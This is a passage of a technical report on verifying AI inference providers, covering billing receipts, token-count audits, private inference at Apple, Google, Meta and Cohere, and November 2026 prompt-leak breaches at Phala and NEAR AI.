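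In a separate test of the proofs, making one took about 148 milliseconds of processor time per call, and checking it took 15. TokenProv delayed an eight-call request by 1.20 seconds if the provider made the proofs immediately, but by only 8.65 milliseconds if the provider just committed to the data and left the proofs until the audit.

The total work was about 1.3 seconds whether or not the proofs were postponed. Postponing them saves the provider work only if the auditor uses spot checks. When the auditor checked a tenth of requests, making and checking the proofs took an average of 124 milliseconds per request served. The provider must keep the underlying data until the audit period ends.

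But these proofs cover very little of the execution. They show only that the provider multiplied the committed token counts by the right prices and that the request's hash matches, not that the model ran or produced that many tokens. A FlashProve proof, which does cover a model's computation, takes about nine seconds of GPU time for 1,024 tokens.

The test of confidential hardware was just as narrow. Keeping the signing key in protected memory added 0.23 milliseconds per receipt, but the counting took place outside that memory. To protect the count, a provider would have to run the whole model in confidential mode, which would reduce throughput by about 1–3% on well-configured B200 chips. TokenProv's design allows for this, and the paper proves mathematically that the complete scheme is sound, but no experiment measured it.

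### Who can still cheat

The researchers also tested TokenProv against a simulated attacker. In each of 100 trials, the attacker submitted up to 16 false bills with valid signatures and learned after each one which check had failed. The attacks included wrong totals, duplicate or missing receipts, evidence taken from other calls, and models the client had not authorized. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attempts and accepted all 100 honest bills. A simpler system that checked only the individual signatures accepted the first false bill in every trial.

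Another comparison system, which had the joint handoffs and one-to-one matching but not TokenProv's checks on the provider's execution, also rejected all 1,600 attempts. It needed about 12 milliseconds less per request than TokenProv. The handoffs and matching were therefore enough to stop these attacks. However, none of the attempts involved a provider signing an inflated count for a call it really ran, which is where proof of execution would matter most.

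Collusion is a greater weakness. When the broker and the provider colluded to submit evidence from the wrong call, the auditor caught them in all 500 trials, because the harness had kept a conflicting record. When the harness and the broker colluded to hide a call, the auditor accepted all 500 false histories, and it did the same when all three colluded. A company that sells a finished agent may well control both the harness and the broker. Its clients would be safer running the harness on their own machines.

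TokenProv also doesn't check whether the work was necessary, so a provider can pad its model's answers and still pass with an accurate bill. Chen and colleagues test for padding from outside the service by sending each question twice, once with an added request that encourages a longer answer. The added request makes a normal service's answers much longer but has little effect on answers that are already padded. In their experiments, the test detected padding 85.1% of the time on average, with false alarms below 2%.

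### CoIn's hash tree

In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) take a different approach to hidden reasoning, aiming to let the client check the token count while the provider keeps the text secret.

The provider divides the model's reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. The auditor chooses an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the provider runs each token and each block through it. The provider then builds a hash tree by hashing these lists and hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. This final hash commits the provider to every token in the tree.

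If a client questions the bill, the auditor asks for a few of the number lists and the neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the final hash. For 4,096 tokens, twelve neighbouring hashes are enough to confirm one token's place. This check stops a provider from billing for more tokens than it committed to, but the provider could have filled the tree with nonsense. TokenProv therefore uses two small neural networks to estimate whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer.

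CoIn's average detection rate was highest, at 94.7%, when the provider had added three fake tokens for every real one. It was 40.1% with one fake token for every ten real ones. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider has less to gain from such small additions, though they would add up over many bills.

The networks also misjudge honest work, partly because real reasoning includes dead ends that have little to do with the answer. The network that compares blocks with answers misjudged about 12% of genuine samples. The auditor lets the provider try again with other blocks, but an honest provider that fails every attempt may have to show the client its reasoning. Even a successful audit reveals some of the reasoning. With 256-token blocks, the auditor saw the number lists for 38% of an honest provider's blocks on average, and a language model could use the lists to reconstruct much of those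 blocks' meaning, though not their wording.

CoIn was also one of the three token audits that Hoque and colleagues defeated. They repeated the genuine reasoning to inflate hidden token counts by an average of 1,469%, undetected by CoIn. An increase of that size would turn a $100 bill into a $1,569 one. They note that a provider could also inflate the count from a token counter in confidential hardware by feeding it invented text.

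Reasoning that the client can read is easier to audit. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a statistical test that adds up evidence of misreporting over many queries. But the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way, so the correct count can be disputed. Hoque and colleagues overcharged by 51% without failing this test.

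### What providers and brokers have to do

Some schemes require less of the provider because they check only the broker. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, Wang and Tian (2026) run the broker's routing software in confidential hardware. The client can specify, for example, that the broker may use provider B only after provider A times out. A signed record then shows the route, the price and the usage the provider reported. The protection also keeps the broker's staff from reading prompts. It added 0.44 milliseconds of latency at the 95th percentile with one request at a time.

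In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes adding to each reply a signature that ties it to the client's request. Brokers that the client trusts can sign a record of any changes they make along the way. The signature shows who vouched for the reply, but not which model wrote it.

| Scheme | What the provider must do | What the broker must do | Basis for the token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Tian | Nothing new | Run its routing software in confidential hardware | The provider's word |
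| Guan | Sign its replies | Sign any changes it makes | Not checked |
| CoIn | Commit to its hidden reasoning and reveal samples | Not covered | Reasoning supplied by the provider |
| TokenProv with signed receipts | Sign handoffs and receipts, and keep records | Sign handoffs and the final bill, and keep records | The provider's signed word |
| TokenProv with full evidence | Also prove the execution or run it in confidential hardware | The same | A proof, or trust in the chip maker |

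TokenProv requires more of brokers than of anyone else, and a broker that profits from unclear bills has little reason to adopt it. Large clients could insist on it in their contracts. An honest broker might welcome it, because the signed handoffs would help it show when an error came from the provider.

A client who buys directly from a provider has no broker to check, so signed receipts add much less. If OpenAI had signed a receipt for the chess move that supposedly took 466,818 output tokens, the signature would have been valid and the arithmetic could have been correct. A spending limit in the client's authorization might have exposed the problem, but only if the client had set it low enough.

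## Private inference at Apple, Google, Meta and the model developers

A provider that rents a confidential machine can prove which software it loaded. Clients still need to know what that software does with their prompts, and whether the provider's staff can access the prompts some other way. Apple, Google and Meta have each built a service meant to answer both questions, an approach the industry calls private inference. These services offer good evidence about who can read a prompt but much less about which model produced the answer. They don't deal with billing, because the phone and messaging app features they power aren't charged by the token.

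### Servers without a login

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone or Mac. Summarising an email uses the cloud, for example, while proofreading runs on the device. The server has to decrypt the email to summarise it, so Apple tried to build a server that nobody can extract the text from.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes custom servers that use Apple chips and a cut-down version of its device software. Apple left out remote login and debugging tools, which engineers normally use to repair a failing server. It also left out general-purpose logging, so a server can send out only predefined measurements and log entries. The server runs only code that Apple has signed, and staff can't add code while it is running. Apple also wrote new software to run the models.

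The server deletes a request's data after returning the answer. It also discards the encryption keys for its storage at each restart, which makes any data left there unreadable.

Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple plans for attackers with physical access. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case, then checks the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. The server gets a certificate only after these checks, and devices send no data to servers without one. Apple has commissioned an independent examination of this process.

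Even if an attacker compromises a server, Apple's design makes it hard to target a particular person. An outside company relays each request and hides the user's IP address, and the device encrypts the request so that only some of the servers can decrypt it. If 50 of 10,000 servers could decrypt each request, one compromised server could decrypt about one request in 200, and the attacker couldn't choose whose.

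This anonymity also makes it harder for Apple to recognise auditors and treat only them honestly. Apple's routing equipment has no access to the user's identity or the prompt, so Apple would have to put any code for spotting auditors on the servers themselves, where researchers might find it.

### A public log of releases

Apple records a hash of all the code in each release in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry without being detected. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the server's attestation and encrypts the request only for servers whose software matches an entry in the log.

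Researchers can download the programs and run them on an ordinary Mac with tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple also publishes the source code of some security components. It pays up to $1 million to anyone who finds a way to run their own code on the servers remotely, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that attestation doesn't cover.

The log deters abuse better than it prevents it. Devices accept a release as soon as it is listed, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish its programs. A release that copied prompts could therefore run for almost three months before outsiders could examine it, although the evidence would then be permanent.

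Apple also writes the software that does the checking. An iPhone update could remove the check, so users depend on researchers to examine the phone's software as well as the server's.

### Source code and actual behaviour

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, examined the software on Apple's devices and found that it uses the published protocol with some differences. They also point out that Apple doesn't provide reproducible builds, which would let outsiders compile the source code and get exactly the same program as Apple. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the published source matches what is running.

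The service behaved differently from Apple's published source code in at least one respect. A device must present a long-lived token, which shows that it may use the service, and a one-time token for each request. The code checks the signature on the long-lived token, but when the researchers overwrote that signature with zeros, the server still processed the request.

They also found that a one-time token worked between two and five times. Tokens from two different Macs worked together, although Apple's documentation describes a check that the tokens belong together. These faults did not expose anyone's prompts, and the researchers still needed a valid one-time token for every request. But the faults show that a correct attestation isn't enough, because someone also has to find out what the approved program does.

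Testing the model was harder than testing the tokens. Apple gives outside developers no direct access to the model, so Dittmar and colleagues had to switch off security protections on a Mac to send their own questions. Each long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests, and they could get only six tokens in a row from one device. These limits protect the service from abuse, but they also restrict outside audits.

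The researchers repeated selected questions between December 2025 and early March 2026 and got the same answers. This suggests that Apple had not changed the model, even though a new one had been announced in January. They could not check the weights directly. Apple protects the model files on its servers against tampering, but its research tools come with demonstration models instead of the ones that answer users.

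### Apple's software on Google's machines

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for its most demanding tasks. The new servers use Intel's confidential virtual machines and, according to NVIDIA, Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. Private inference therefore doesn't require custom servers, but Apple and Google had to add a lot to the standard technology.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company doesn't rely on confidential virtual machines alone, because an attacker with privileged access to the host might still learn secrets indirectly, for example from timing. Apple therefore wants outsiders to be able to inspect everything from the firmware up. Google Cloud describes an open-source host system that the two companies developed for this purpose. A separate virtual machine, closed to outside input, holds the encryption keys.

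Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the service. Apple requires components that could leak user data to have attestation backed by at least two independent vendors. Both measures should help against the forged attestations that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated, because an attacker would also need a machine on the ledger and a way to defeat a second vendor's check.

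The arrangement also splits control, since Apple decides which software runs and Google controls the buildings. However, Apple launched the service with only some of these protections in place and planned to add the rest during a summer preview.

### Google checks its own servers

Google's own service, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a hardened version of the TPU platform offers protection comparable to that of ordinary confidential hardware. AMD confidential machines handle the requests on their way to the TPUs. As at Apple, staff can't log in to the servers, and outside companies hide users' IP addresses.

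The big difference is that Google checks the server's attestation itself, so the user's phone relies on Google to have done the check properly. The phone encrypts its request with a key it already trusts, and an internal Google service holds the matching private key. That service decrypts data only for a server with a pass from Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the pass after checking the server's attestation.

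Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, concluded that it protects users well against a rogue employee. But Google as a whole could still expose their data, for example by having Borg Prime approve a modified server that sent copies elsewhere.

The reviewers consider this power unavoidable, since a company that designs its own chips can always build in a hidden way to extract data. Computing on encrypted data would prevent this but is far too slow for AI models. The reviewers' argument about chips also applies to Apple's own servers, but the Borg Prime example does not, because Apple would have to list the modified software in a public log before any device would use it.

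Anderson and colleagues reported 11 findings: three of medium risk, four of low risk and four for information only. Two of the medium-risk findings could let an attacker overload the system. The third could reveal who had sent a request, because if only one person was using the service at a given moment, Google could match that person's login to the request that followed. Google replied that the large number of simultaneous users makes such matching difficult.

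The review took 100 person-days but excluded the AMD platform and the phone apps. The reviewers lacked access to Google's systems, so they had to rely on a demonstration over a shared screen to check that crashes did not save users' data.

Only Google and auditors it admitted could verify the components at that time. Google publishes hashes of its server programs before the programs handle requests. In November 2025, it planned to also let outside experts inspect the attestations.

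### Meta's hash of the model

Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests wording for new ones. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated in October 2026) describes the system, which is built around components that any provider can get: AMD processors, Nvidia H100 GPUs and the vLLM serving program.

WhatsApp checks the server's attestation against a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Having an outside company keep the log makes it harder for Meta to add or change entries secretly. But the log lacks the hash tree that would let anyone detect a deleted entry, so users have to trust Cloudflare too.

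Meta's evidence of which model is running is stronger than what Apple and Google describe. Meta's log includes a hash of the model's weights, and the server loads a model only if its hash has a valid entry in the log. WhatsApp checks the software that receives the request, and that software checks the servers running the model. Meta therefore can't switch to an unlisted model without changing software that outsiders can inspect.

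Users can't identify the model from its hash, because Meta keeps the weights and system prompts private. If Meta replaced a large model with a small one, researchers would see a new entry but not what had changed. Model entries also remain valid for months, so more than one model could be approved at once.

| Service | Who checks the attestation | What outsiders can inspect | Evidence about the weights |
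|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | Server programs and some source code | Protected against tampering, but secret |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google's own systems | Hashes of programs; more for auditors Google admits | The published hashes cover programs |
| Meta's Private Processing | WhatsApp on the user's phone | Server programs, for eligible researchers | Logged hash of secret weights |

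Meta's engineers can't log in to these servers either. They diagnose faults with a program that accepts a limited set of commands. A line from an application log can leave the server only if it matches an approved pattern. Meta releases a new base system about once a week and a new list of withdrawn software every three hours. Staff have to maintain each of these procedures.

Meta runs its own machines, so the physical attacks that AMD excludes from its threat model are still a risk. Meta argues that the unencrypted links between its H100s are hard to tap because of their speed and a lack of commercial equipment. The log also lists the processors that Meta has authorised. This should keep out a computer that uses a key stolen from an unlisted processor, but it doesn't protect users if Meta attacks its own machines.

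### Companies that sell access to models

Business clients need evidence about the model and the bill, as well as about privacy. The Canadian developer Cohere took a step towards this on 16 September 2026 by adding confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a dedicated copy of a Cohere model. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the service runs on Intel or AMD confidential machines with Nvidia GPUs.

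Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report, though Kerner found it unclear whether the system runs the check for each request or only at start-up. Intel's verification service compares the machine with a configuration that Cohere has registered. Customers can also run the check with open-source tools, so they don't have to rely on a Cohere app the way WhatsApp users rely on Meta's.

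Cohere plans to make all of Model Vault's serving software open source so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. Auditors could also see whether it checks the hash of the weights and counts tokens correctly. Until Cohere publishes the code, customers have to trust what the company says about the software.

A dedicated copy simplifies some of this, since one customer's data never shares a model server with another's. But it also removes the protection Apple gets from spreading requests across many servers, because an attacker who wanted a particular customer's data would know which machine to attack.

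OpenAI and Anthropic are at an earlier stage. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had already published white papers on the subject. Smaller providers such as Phala and NEAR AI already sell private inference.

Clients can't yet check anything from a test or a white paper. If OpenAI launches such a service, it could log a hash of each model's secret weights, as Meta does. Clients and resellers could then confirm that a model hadn't changed since its release, but not that it was as large or as capable as OpenAI claimed. The protected software could also sign each token count, including hidden reasoning tokens.

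### No published overhead

None of these companies appears to have published the overhead of private inference. Apple's and Google's descriptions of their systems give no figures for lost speed or extra machines, and Meta's white paper has no section on performance. Cohere doesn't charge extra for confidential computing, but that doesn't show what the protection costs the company.

The published slowdowns for confidential GPUs would account for only part of the provider's cost. Meta, for example, discards the model's stored computation when a request ends. This prevents timing leaks between users, but the model then has to process the whole conversation again at every turn.

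If each of five turns adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 15,000 tokens in total instead of 5,000. With 50 turns, it processes 1,275,000 instead of 50,000, or about 25 times as many. The extra processing matters little for a single summary of unread messages, but it could make a long coding session very expensive. A provider could keep the stored computation in protected memory between turns, but it would then be keeping users' data, which Apple and Meta both set out to avoid.

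Outside reviews add to operating costs. If a security firm charged $2,000 per person-day, a review as long as NCC Group's would cost $200,000, and a major redesign might require another one. Google can spread that cost over far more requests than a small provider can. A small provider could save engineering work by using standard confidential machines and serving known business customers, who may not need anonymous tokens or outside relays. It would still have to publish its software and find someone qualified to examine it.

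## Security failures at private inference providers in November 2026

Phala and NEAR AI sell private inference to any business, without the custom servers that Apple and Google use for their services. In November 2026 both companies disclosed break-ins that gave attackers access to clients' prompts. Phala had left a server in a mode that bypassed the confidential hardware's protection, and NEAR AI had a flaw in software running inside the protected machine, so neither attacker had to defeat the hardware itself.

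### Fake keys in two million prompts

HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, discovered the Phala breach without the provider's help. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) describes planting fake secrets in two million prompts and waiting for someone to use them. According to the news digest *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt contained a unique web address and canary credentials, which are fake Amazon cloud keys tied to an empty account. Nobody has an honest reason to try such a key, and if someone does, the researchers can tell which prompt that person read.

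At least three providers showed signs of leaking prompts. All three learned of their breaches from the researchers, according to the digest's Chinese edition, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). At one, someone had taken every test prompt sent during several short periods and, within hours, tried some of the keys in those prompts.

If someone uses a canary key, that is strong evidence of a leak, but the absence of any use proves little. Suppose a thief copies one request in 1,000 and tries a tenth of the keys found there. Each canary key then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, so with 10,000 of them there is a 63% chance that at least one will reveal the theft. A thief who wanted only business plans or medical records might never try a key.

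However, the method is cheap. Two million prompts of 500 tokens each would cost about $500 at 50 cents per million tokens, plus the researchers' time.

### Promises to keep no data

Many providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. At two of the three breached providers, some of the stolen prompts were marked ZDR. A provider can keep this promise and still have prompts stolen, because an attacker inside the system can copy them while the model is answering.

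Other ZDR failures involved no break-in. Moore's team found that one Chinese AI lab's systems extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". On 24 November the Chinese developer MiniMax acknowledged that its security monitoring had similarly saved addresses from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. It said it had switched this off for the affected routes, deleted the addresses, and found no other disclosure of prompts or answers.

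A written contract doesn't guarantee zero data retention (ZDR) either. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) cites a disclosure by Notion, a note-taking software company, that Fireworks AI had kept Notion's data despite committing to ZDR by contract.

A client's ZDR setting may also fail to reach everyone who handles the prompt. A request sent through an aggregator such as OpenRouter often passes through several companies, each of which can read all of it. Moore's team also tested a resale market where the lowest bidder answers each request. Sellers could turn on logging and keep clients' prompts. The sellers the researchers traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the researchers' test servers.

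Clients can avoid these intermediaries by running an open model themselves, but Dragos recommends that most teams do so only for their most sensitive work. The cheapest complete machine Dragos listed costs $6,950.

### Phala's server in developer mode

Phala sells only confidential inference, so its clients expect hardware to enforce ZDR. Miller argues that the hardware would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly, but the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to get past Phala's outer defenses, and did so through its monitoring dashboard, which the confidential hardware did not protect.

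Phala had received warnings about this kind of mistake. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that some of its live traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode. *Is private inference real yet?*, an online tracker, records that on 5 May 2026 a Phala deployment was running a developer version of its operating system that let the operator log in remotely. Apple and Meta removed remote logins from their servers to prevent this kind of access.

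The company had suffered a separate break-in that spring. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw, patched on 1 June, in the interface that customers use to manage their rented confidential machines. Phala later explained that an attacker had used the flaw to replace the start-up script on other customers' machines with one that copied their secrets. The flaw was in the system that decided who could change a machine's settings, and attestation still worked correctly.

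Clients who used Phala through OpenRouter already had less protection, because OpenRouter receives the prompt before Phala does. Even a perfectly secure server at Phala could not have kept the prompt private from OpenRouter.

### A flaw inside the protected machine

An attacker took control of SGLang, the serving program on NEAR AI's server, while the server was running in confidential mode. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, says that on 8 November the attacker could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them.

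The attacker used that server to reach other parts of the company's infrastructure. They downloaded account details for about 100 users and accessed 18 AI agents running outside the confidential hardware, along with the agents' chat histories, settings and logs. Two customers' access keys were exposed in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had reached stored private conversations or uploaded files.

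NEAR AI attributes the breach to a vulnerability in SGLang. In Miller's account, NEAR AI bears more of the responsibility. The vulnerable administrative function should have required a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy (the program that receives requests and passes them to the model), let the attacker's request through. Miller dates the attack to 6–8 November.

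Attestation probably would not have alerted clients, because the server had loaded the software they expected. The hardware blocked the operator from accessing the server's memory, but it could not distinguish SGLang's normal operation from its execution of an attacker's commands.

### Dozens of reviews and one professional audit

Volunteers nearly prevented the attack on NEAR AI. The company publishes the code and settings of its confidential service, and teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, has reviewed every software image (a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs to run) that NEAR AI has released since July. Miller counts dozens of these reviews.

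In August, teemoon's reviewers noted that SGLang's administrative functions required no password. In September, they noted that only NEAR AI's proxy blocked outside requests to those functions. But they missed both steps of the attack, as they later acknowledged. The proxy had a flaw, and one of the functions could run an attacker's code.

This is good evidence that outsiders can find serious weaknesses in published software. It also suggests that publishing a warning isn't enough, because the password was still missing in November. The provider needs someone whose job is to read outside reviews and act on them.

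Volunteers can also miss the same flaw repeatedly. In November a researcher known as KTibow showed that a flaw in the encryption used by Venice, which resells private inference, could let an insider or an intruder on Venice's servers read the model's answers. Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without noticing the flaw, and Miller had done one of those reviews.

The only professional audit Miller found of this software was a 2025 review by the security firm zkSecurity of dstack, the open-source system that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encryption all depend on. The review would not have covered the passwords and proxies that NEAR AI added around dstack. Miller also knew of no bug bounty covering these providers, whereas Apple pays up to $1 million for a serious flaw.

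Paid reviewers have found problems that users would be unlikely to notice. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a weakness in Meta's original attestation reports. The reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random value chosen by the client, so an attacker who broke into a server once could have saved its report and encryption keys, then impersonated that server indefinitely.

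### The work of running a protected service

These failures point to at least seven jobs that a provider of private inference has to keep doing after it buys the hardware.

| Task | Why the provider has to do it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Block developer and debug modes | Phala's breached server was in a bypass mode | At every start-up |
| Review the software and its settings | NEAR AI had left administrative functions without a password | At every release |
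| Make builds reproducible | Outsiders need to match the published code to the running program | At every release |
| Keep attestation logs | Investigators need to know what ran on the day of an attack | Continuously |
| Patch outside software | NEAR AI's attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang | Whenever someone finds a flaw |
| Secure systems outside the protected machine | Phala's attackers used its dashboard and its management interface | Continuously |
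| Watch for attacks without reading prompts | Three providers did not notice their own breaches | Continuously |

Patching is harder than on an ordinary server because every fix changes the program's hash. When NEAR AI repaired SGLang on all its servers, a client that accepted only the old hash would have refused the repaired version, while one that still accepted the old hash could have connected to an unrepaired server. The provider therefore has to publish the new hash, give clients time to adopt it, and then get them to reject the old one. For processor firmware, WhatsApp sets a minimum patch level in its app. The app checks the server's level against a certificate signed by AMD, which compromised firmware can't forge.

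A provider can make its own software builds reproducible and still rent a machine whose firmware nobody outside the cloud company can rebuild. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that a request to Google Cloud for reproducible firmware was unsuccessful because Google builds the firmware with private tools.

Systems outside the protected machine need ordinary computer security, but attackers are paying more attention to them. Microsoft (2026) examined break-ins at three kinds of AI system, including the gateway program LiteLLM, and found that such systems exposed model providers' keys and database passwords. Microsoft advises companies to list every management interface that outsiders can reach, restrict administrators' access, and watch for gateways that unexpectedly start programs or read secrets.

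Many companies look for attacks by inspecting the data that passes through their systems. Private inference providers have promised not to do that, and MiniMax's monitoring shows how a security tool can break the promise. Providers can instead use canaries, sending their own fake prompts containing keys through the service and watching for anyone who uses those keys, without reading any client's prompt.

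Neither Phala nor NEAR AI appears to have published how many people this work requires. The 5–15% overhead that Phala advertises for confidential hardware refers to speed, not staffing. If "dozens" means at least 24 images between July and November, a provider like NEAR AI releases about 58 a year. At three person-days per review and $2,000 per person-day, reviewing them all would by itself cost about $350,000 a year. Three days is a low estimate, since NCC Group spent 100 person-days on its single review of Google's system.

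The cost of reviews depends on how often the software changes and hardly at all on how many clients use it, so it would be a much greater burden for a small provider. Providers that share software such as dstack could split the cost of reviewing it, but each would still have to check its own settings.

### Proving that a program keeps no data

Kang proposes replacing some of this review with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program follows a stated rule in every possible run. A reviewer who reads the code and tests many inputs may still miss the one that causes a leak. A proof covers every input, as long as its assumptions about the computer are correct.

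Verity, one of two versions of Kang's project Confine, is a service designed from the start to be easy to verify. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Its proofs establish that each successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted channel of the client who asked. This rules out leaks through reused memory. For example, a model stores intermediate results in memory while answering Alice's question about her medical record. If the program reused that memory without clearing it properly, Alice's data could affect an answer to Bob, even though the program had never saved a file.

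Bastion, developed with the company Intrinsic Technologies, proves limits on what an existing program, llama2.c, can do, without changing its code. The compiled program cannot create, change or delete files, and can send output only through one private channel. The proof holds for any weights arranged like those of Llama 2 7B, so a provider could fine-tune the model without repeating the proof.

These guarantees do not prove that a whole company keeps no data. The client still needs attestation to know that the verified program is running, and must trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. Formal verification could have helped against an attack like the one on NEAR AI, where an intruder made the serving program do something it was not designed to do. It would not have helped Phala's clients if Phala had run the verified program on a server in bypass mode. It also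 does not stop a reseller from copying the prompt before forwarding it.

Clients also need evidence that the approved software is the right software. In an earlier audit of six confidential inference systems, Kang and colleagues found nine recurring kinds of failure. Some of these could let verification pass when the service ran the wrong model, or when there was no evidence that the CPU and GPU had worked on the same request. The tracker records a live example from May 2026, when a client program compared model names and found that a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 had gone to a Qwen model.

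A finished proof adds no work to individual requests, but the provider has to write the proof and use software simple enough to verify. llama2.c is a short program that runs on a CPU and serves one request at a time. Commercial programs such as SGLang and vLLM manage many clients on several GPUs, and their developers change them constantly. A provider that switched to llama2.c today would lose far more speed than it would by using confidential mode. To keep its fast software, it would have to write a proof for a much larger program and update the proof with each relevant change.

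### Removal from a marketplace

OpenRouter acted against providers without waiting for a regulator or a court. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), dated 22 November, it announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's version of a particular model. OpenRouter said the researchers had found no breach of its own systems, and that it had notified every customer who might be affected.

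By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers. Miller reports that they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala.

Phala's traffic shows how severe this penalty can be. According to *Inférence privée*, the French version of Phala's product page, OpenRouter sent it 41.6 billion tokens across ten models on 25 October. A later version, *Private Inference*, gives 648,000 for 11 November, a fall of more than 99.99%. Miller found no OpenRouter traffic to Phala after that date, and says OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's business. The traffic stopped eight days before Moore published, so OpenRouter seems to have acted before any public pressure.

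Phala's October prices ranged from about 3 cents per million tokens for some cached input to $15 for some output. If it earned an average of 20 cents per million tokens, 41.6 billion tokens a day would bring in about $8,300, or $3 million a year. At that rate, Phala would lose as much revenue in six weeks off the marketplace as it would spend on a year of the software reviews estimated above. The threat of removal therefore gives a small provider a strong financial reason to pay for better security, even if no client checks its attestations.

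The threat of removal is weaker for a provider that sells mainly to customers directly. It also depends on how consistently the marketplace removes providers. Together AI published a notice about prompts leaked in June and July, but was apparently not among the three providers removed. OpenRouter says only that it based the removals on its investigations, so outsiders can't judge whether it treated providers equally. OpenRouter also earns money from the traffic it sends to providers, which could make it reluctant to remove a very popular one.

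OpenRouter is now adapting Moore's method to test providers continuously, and is checking network paths to find providers that forward requests to other companies. Endpoints that lost ZDR status must pass validation to regain it. Clients will then have a regular auditor in OpenRouter, which can cut off a provider's income but can also read every prompt they send through it.

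## The cases compared: the cost to one provider, and what the published figures omit

A marketplace such as OpenRouter can give providers a reason to offer proof, but each provider must still choose a mechanism and pay for it. The published overheads are hard to compare because some are delays per request, others are shares of computing time, and others are amounts of stored data. The table lists the researchers' own figures.

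| Mechanism | What it proves | Who the client must trust | Serving or training overhead | Audit cost | Stored data | Special hardware | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers resemble those of a reference copy | The source of the reference copy | None | Under $1 | None | None | 31 hosted Llama models |
| AFTUNE, fine-tuning | Sampled blocks of training are genuine | CPU maker | 11–36% | 21–122 s per block | 131–304 GB per 2,048 examples | CPU enclave | 14 billion parameters |
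| AFTUNE, answers | Sampled parts of an answer are genuine | CPU maker | 4–15% | 6–27 s per block | 0.84–3.75 MB per request | CPU enclave | 14 billion |
| IMMACULATE | The provider does not often swap or quantize the model | CPU maker | 0.3–1% | 400–900 times the answer's computing time | About 1 KB per token | CPU enclave | 70 billion |
| Token-DiFR | An open model produced the answer | Whoever reruns the model | None | A fifth to a third of the answer's computing time | Only the text | A GPU for the auditor | 30 billion |
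| FlashProve | The committed model computed the result | No person or company | About 72 times normal computing, if the provider proves everything | 17–21 s to check a proof | 18.8 MB per proof | None | 400 billion |
| Confidential B200s | Approved software is running, and the operator cannot read prompts | Chip makers and whoever holds the machine | 1–3% | Not measured | Almost none | Confidential CPUs and GPUs | 397 billion |
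| TokenProv, signed receipts | The bill matches the calls the provider accepted | The provider, for the token count | 54–66 ms per eight-call request | 33–42 ms | 140 KB per request | None | 14 billion |

Apple, Google and Meta are not in the comparison because they have published no overhead figures for their private services. Of the cases compared, only the confidential B200s hide prompts from the operator, so a client who needs confidentiality can't choose a cheaper option.

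### Ten million requests a day

A hypothetical provider answers 10 million requests a day with a 70-billion-parameter model. Each request has a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and an answer of 2,048. With 128 requests of that size in progress at once, Asad and Grunseid measured 6,042 tokens a second from eight B200 GPUs running MiniMax-M2.7, so each answer took about 2.7 seconds of one GPU's time. If each of the provider's answers takes three seconds of GPU time, the provider needs about 350 GPUs running constantly. At an assumed $5 an hour per GPU, serving costs about $41,700 a day.

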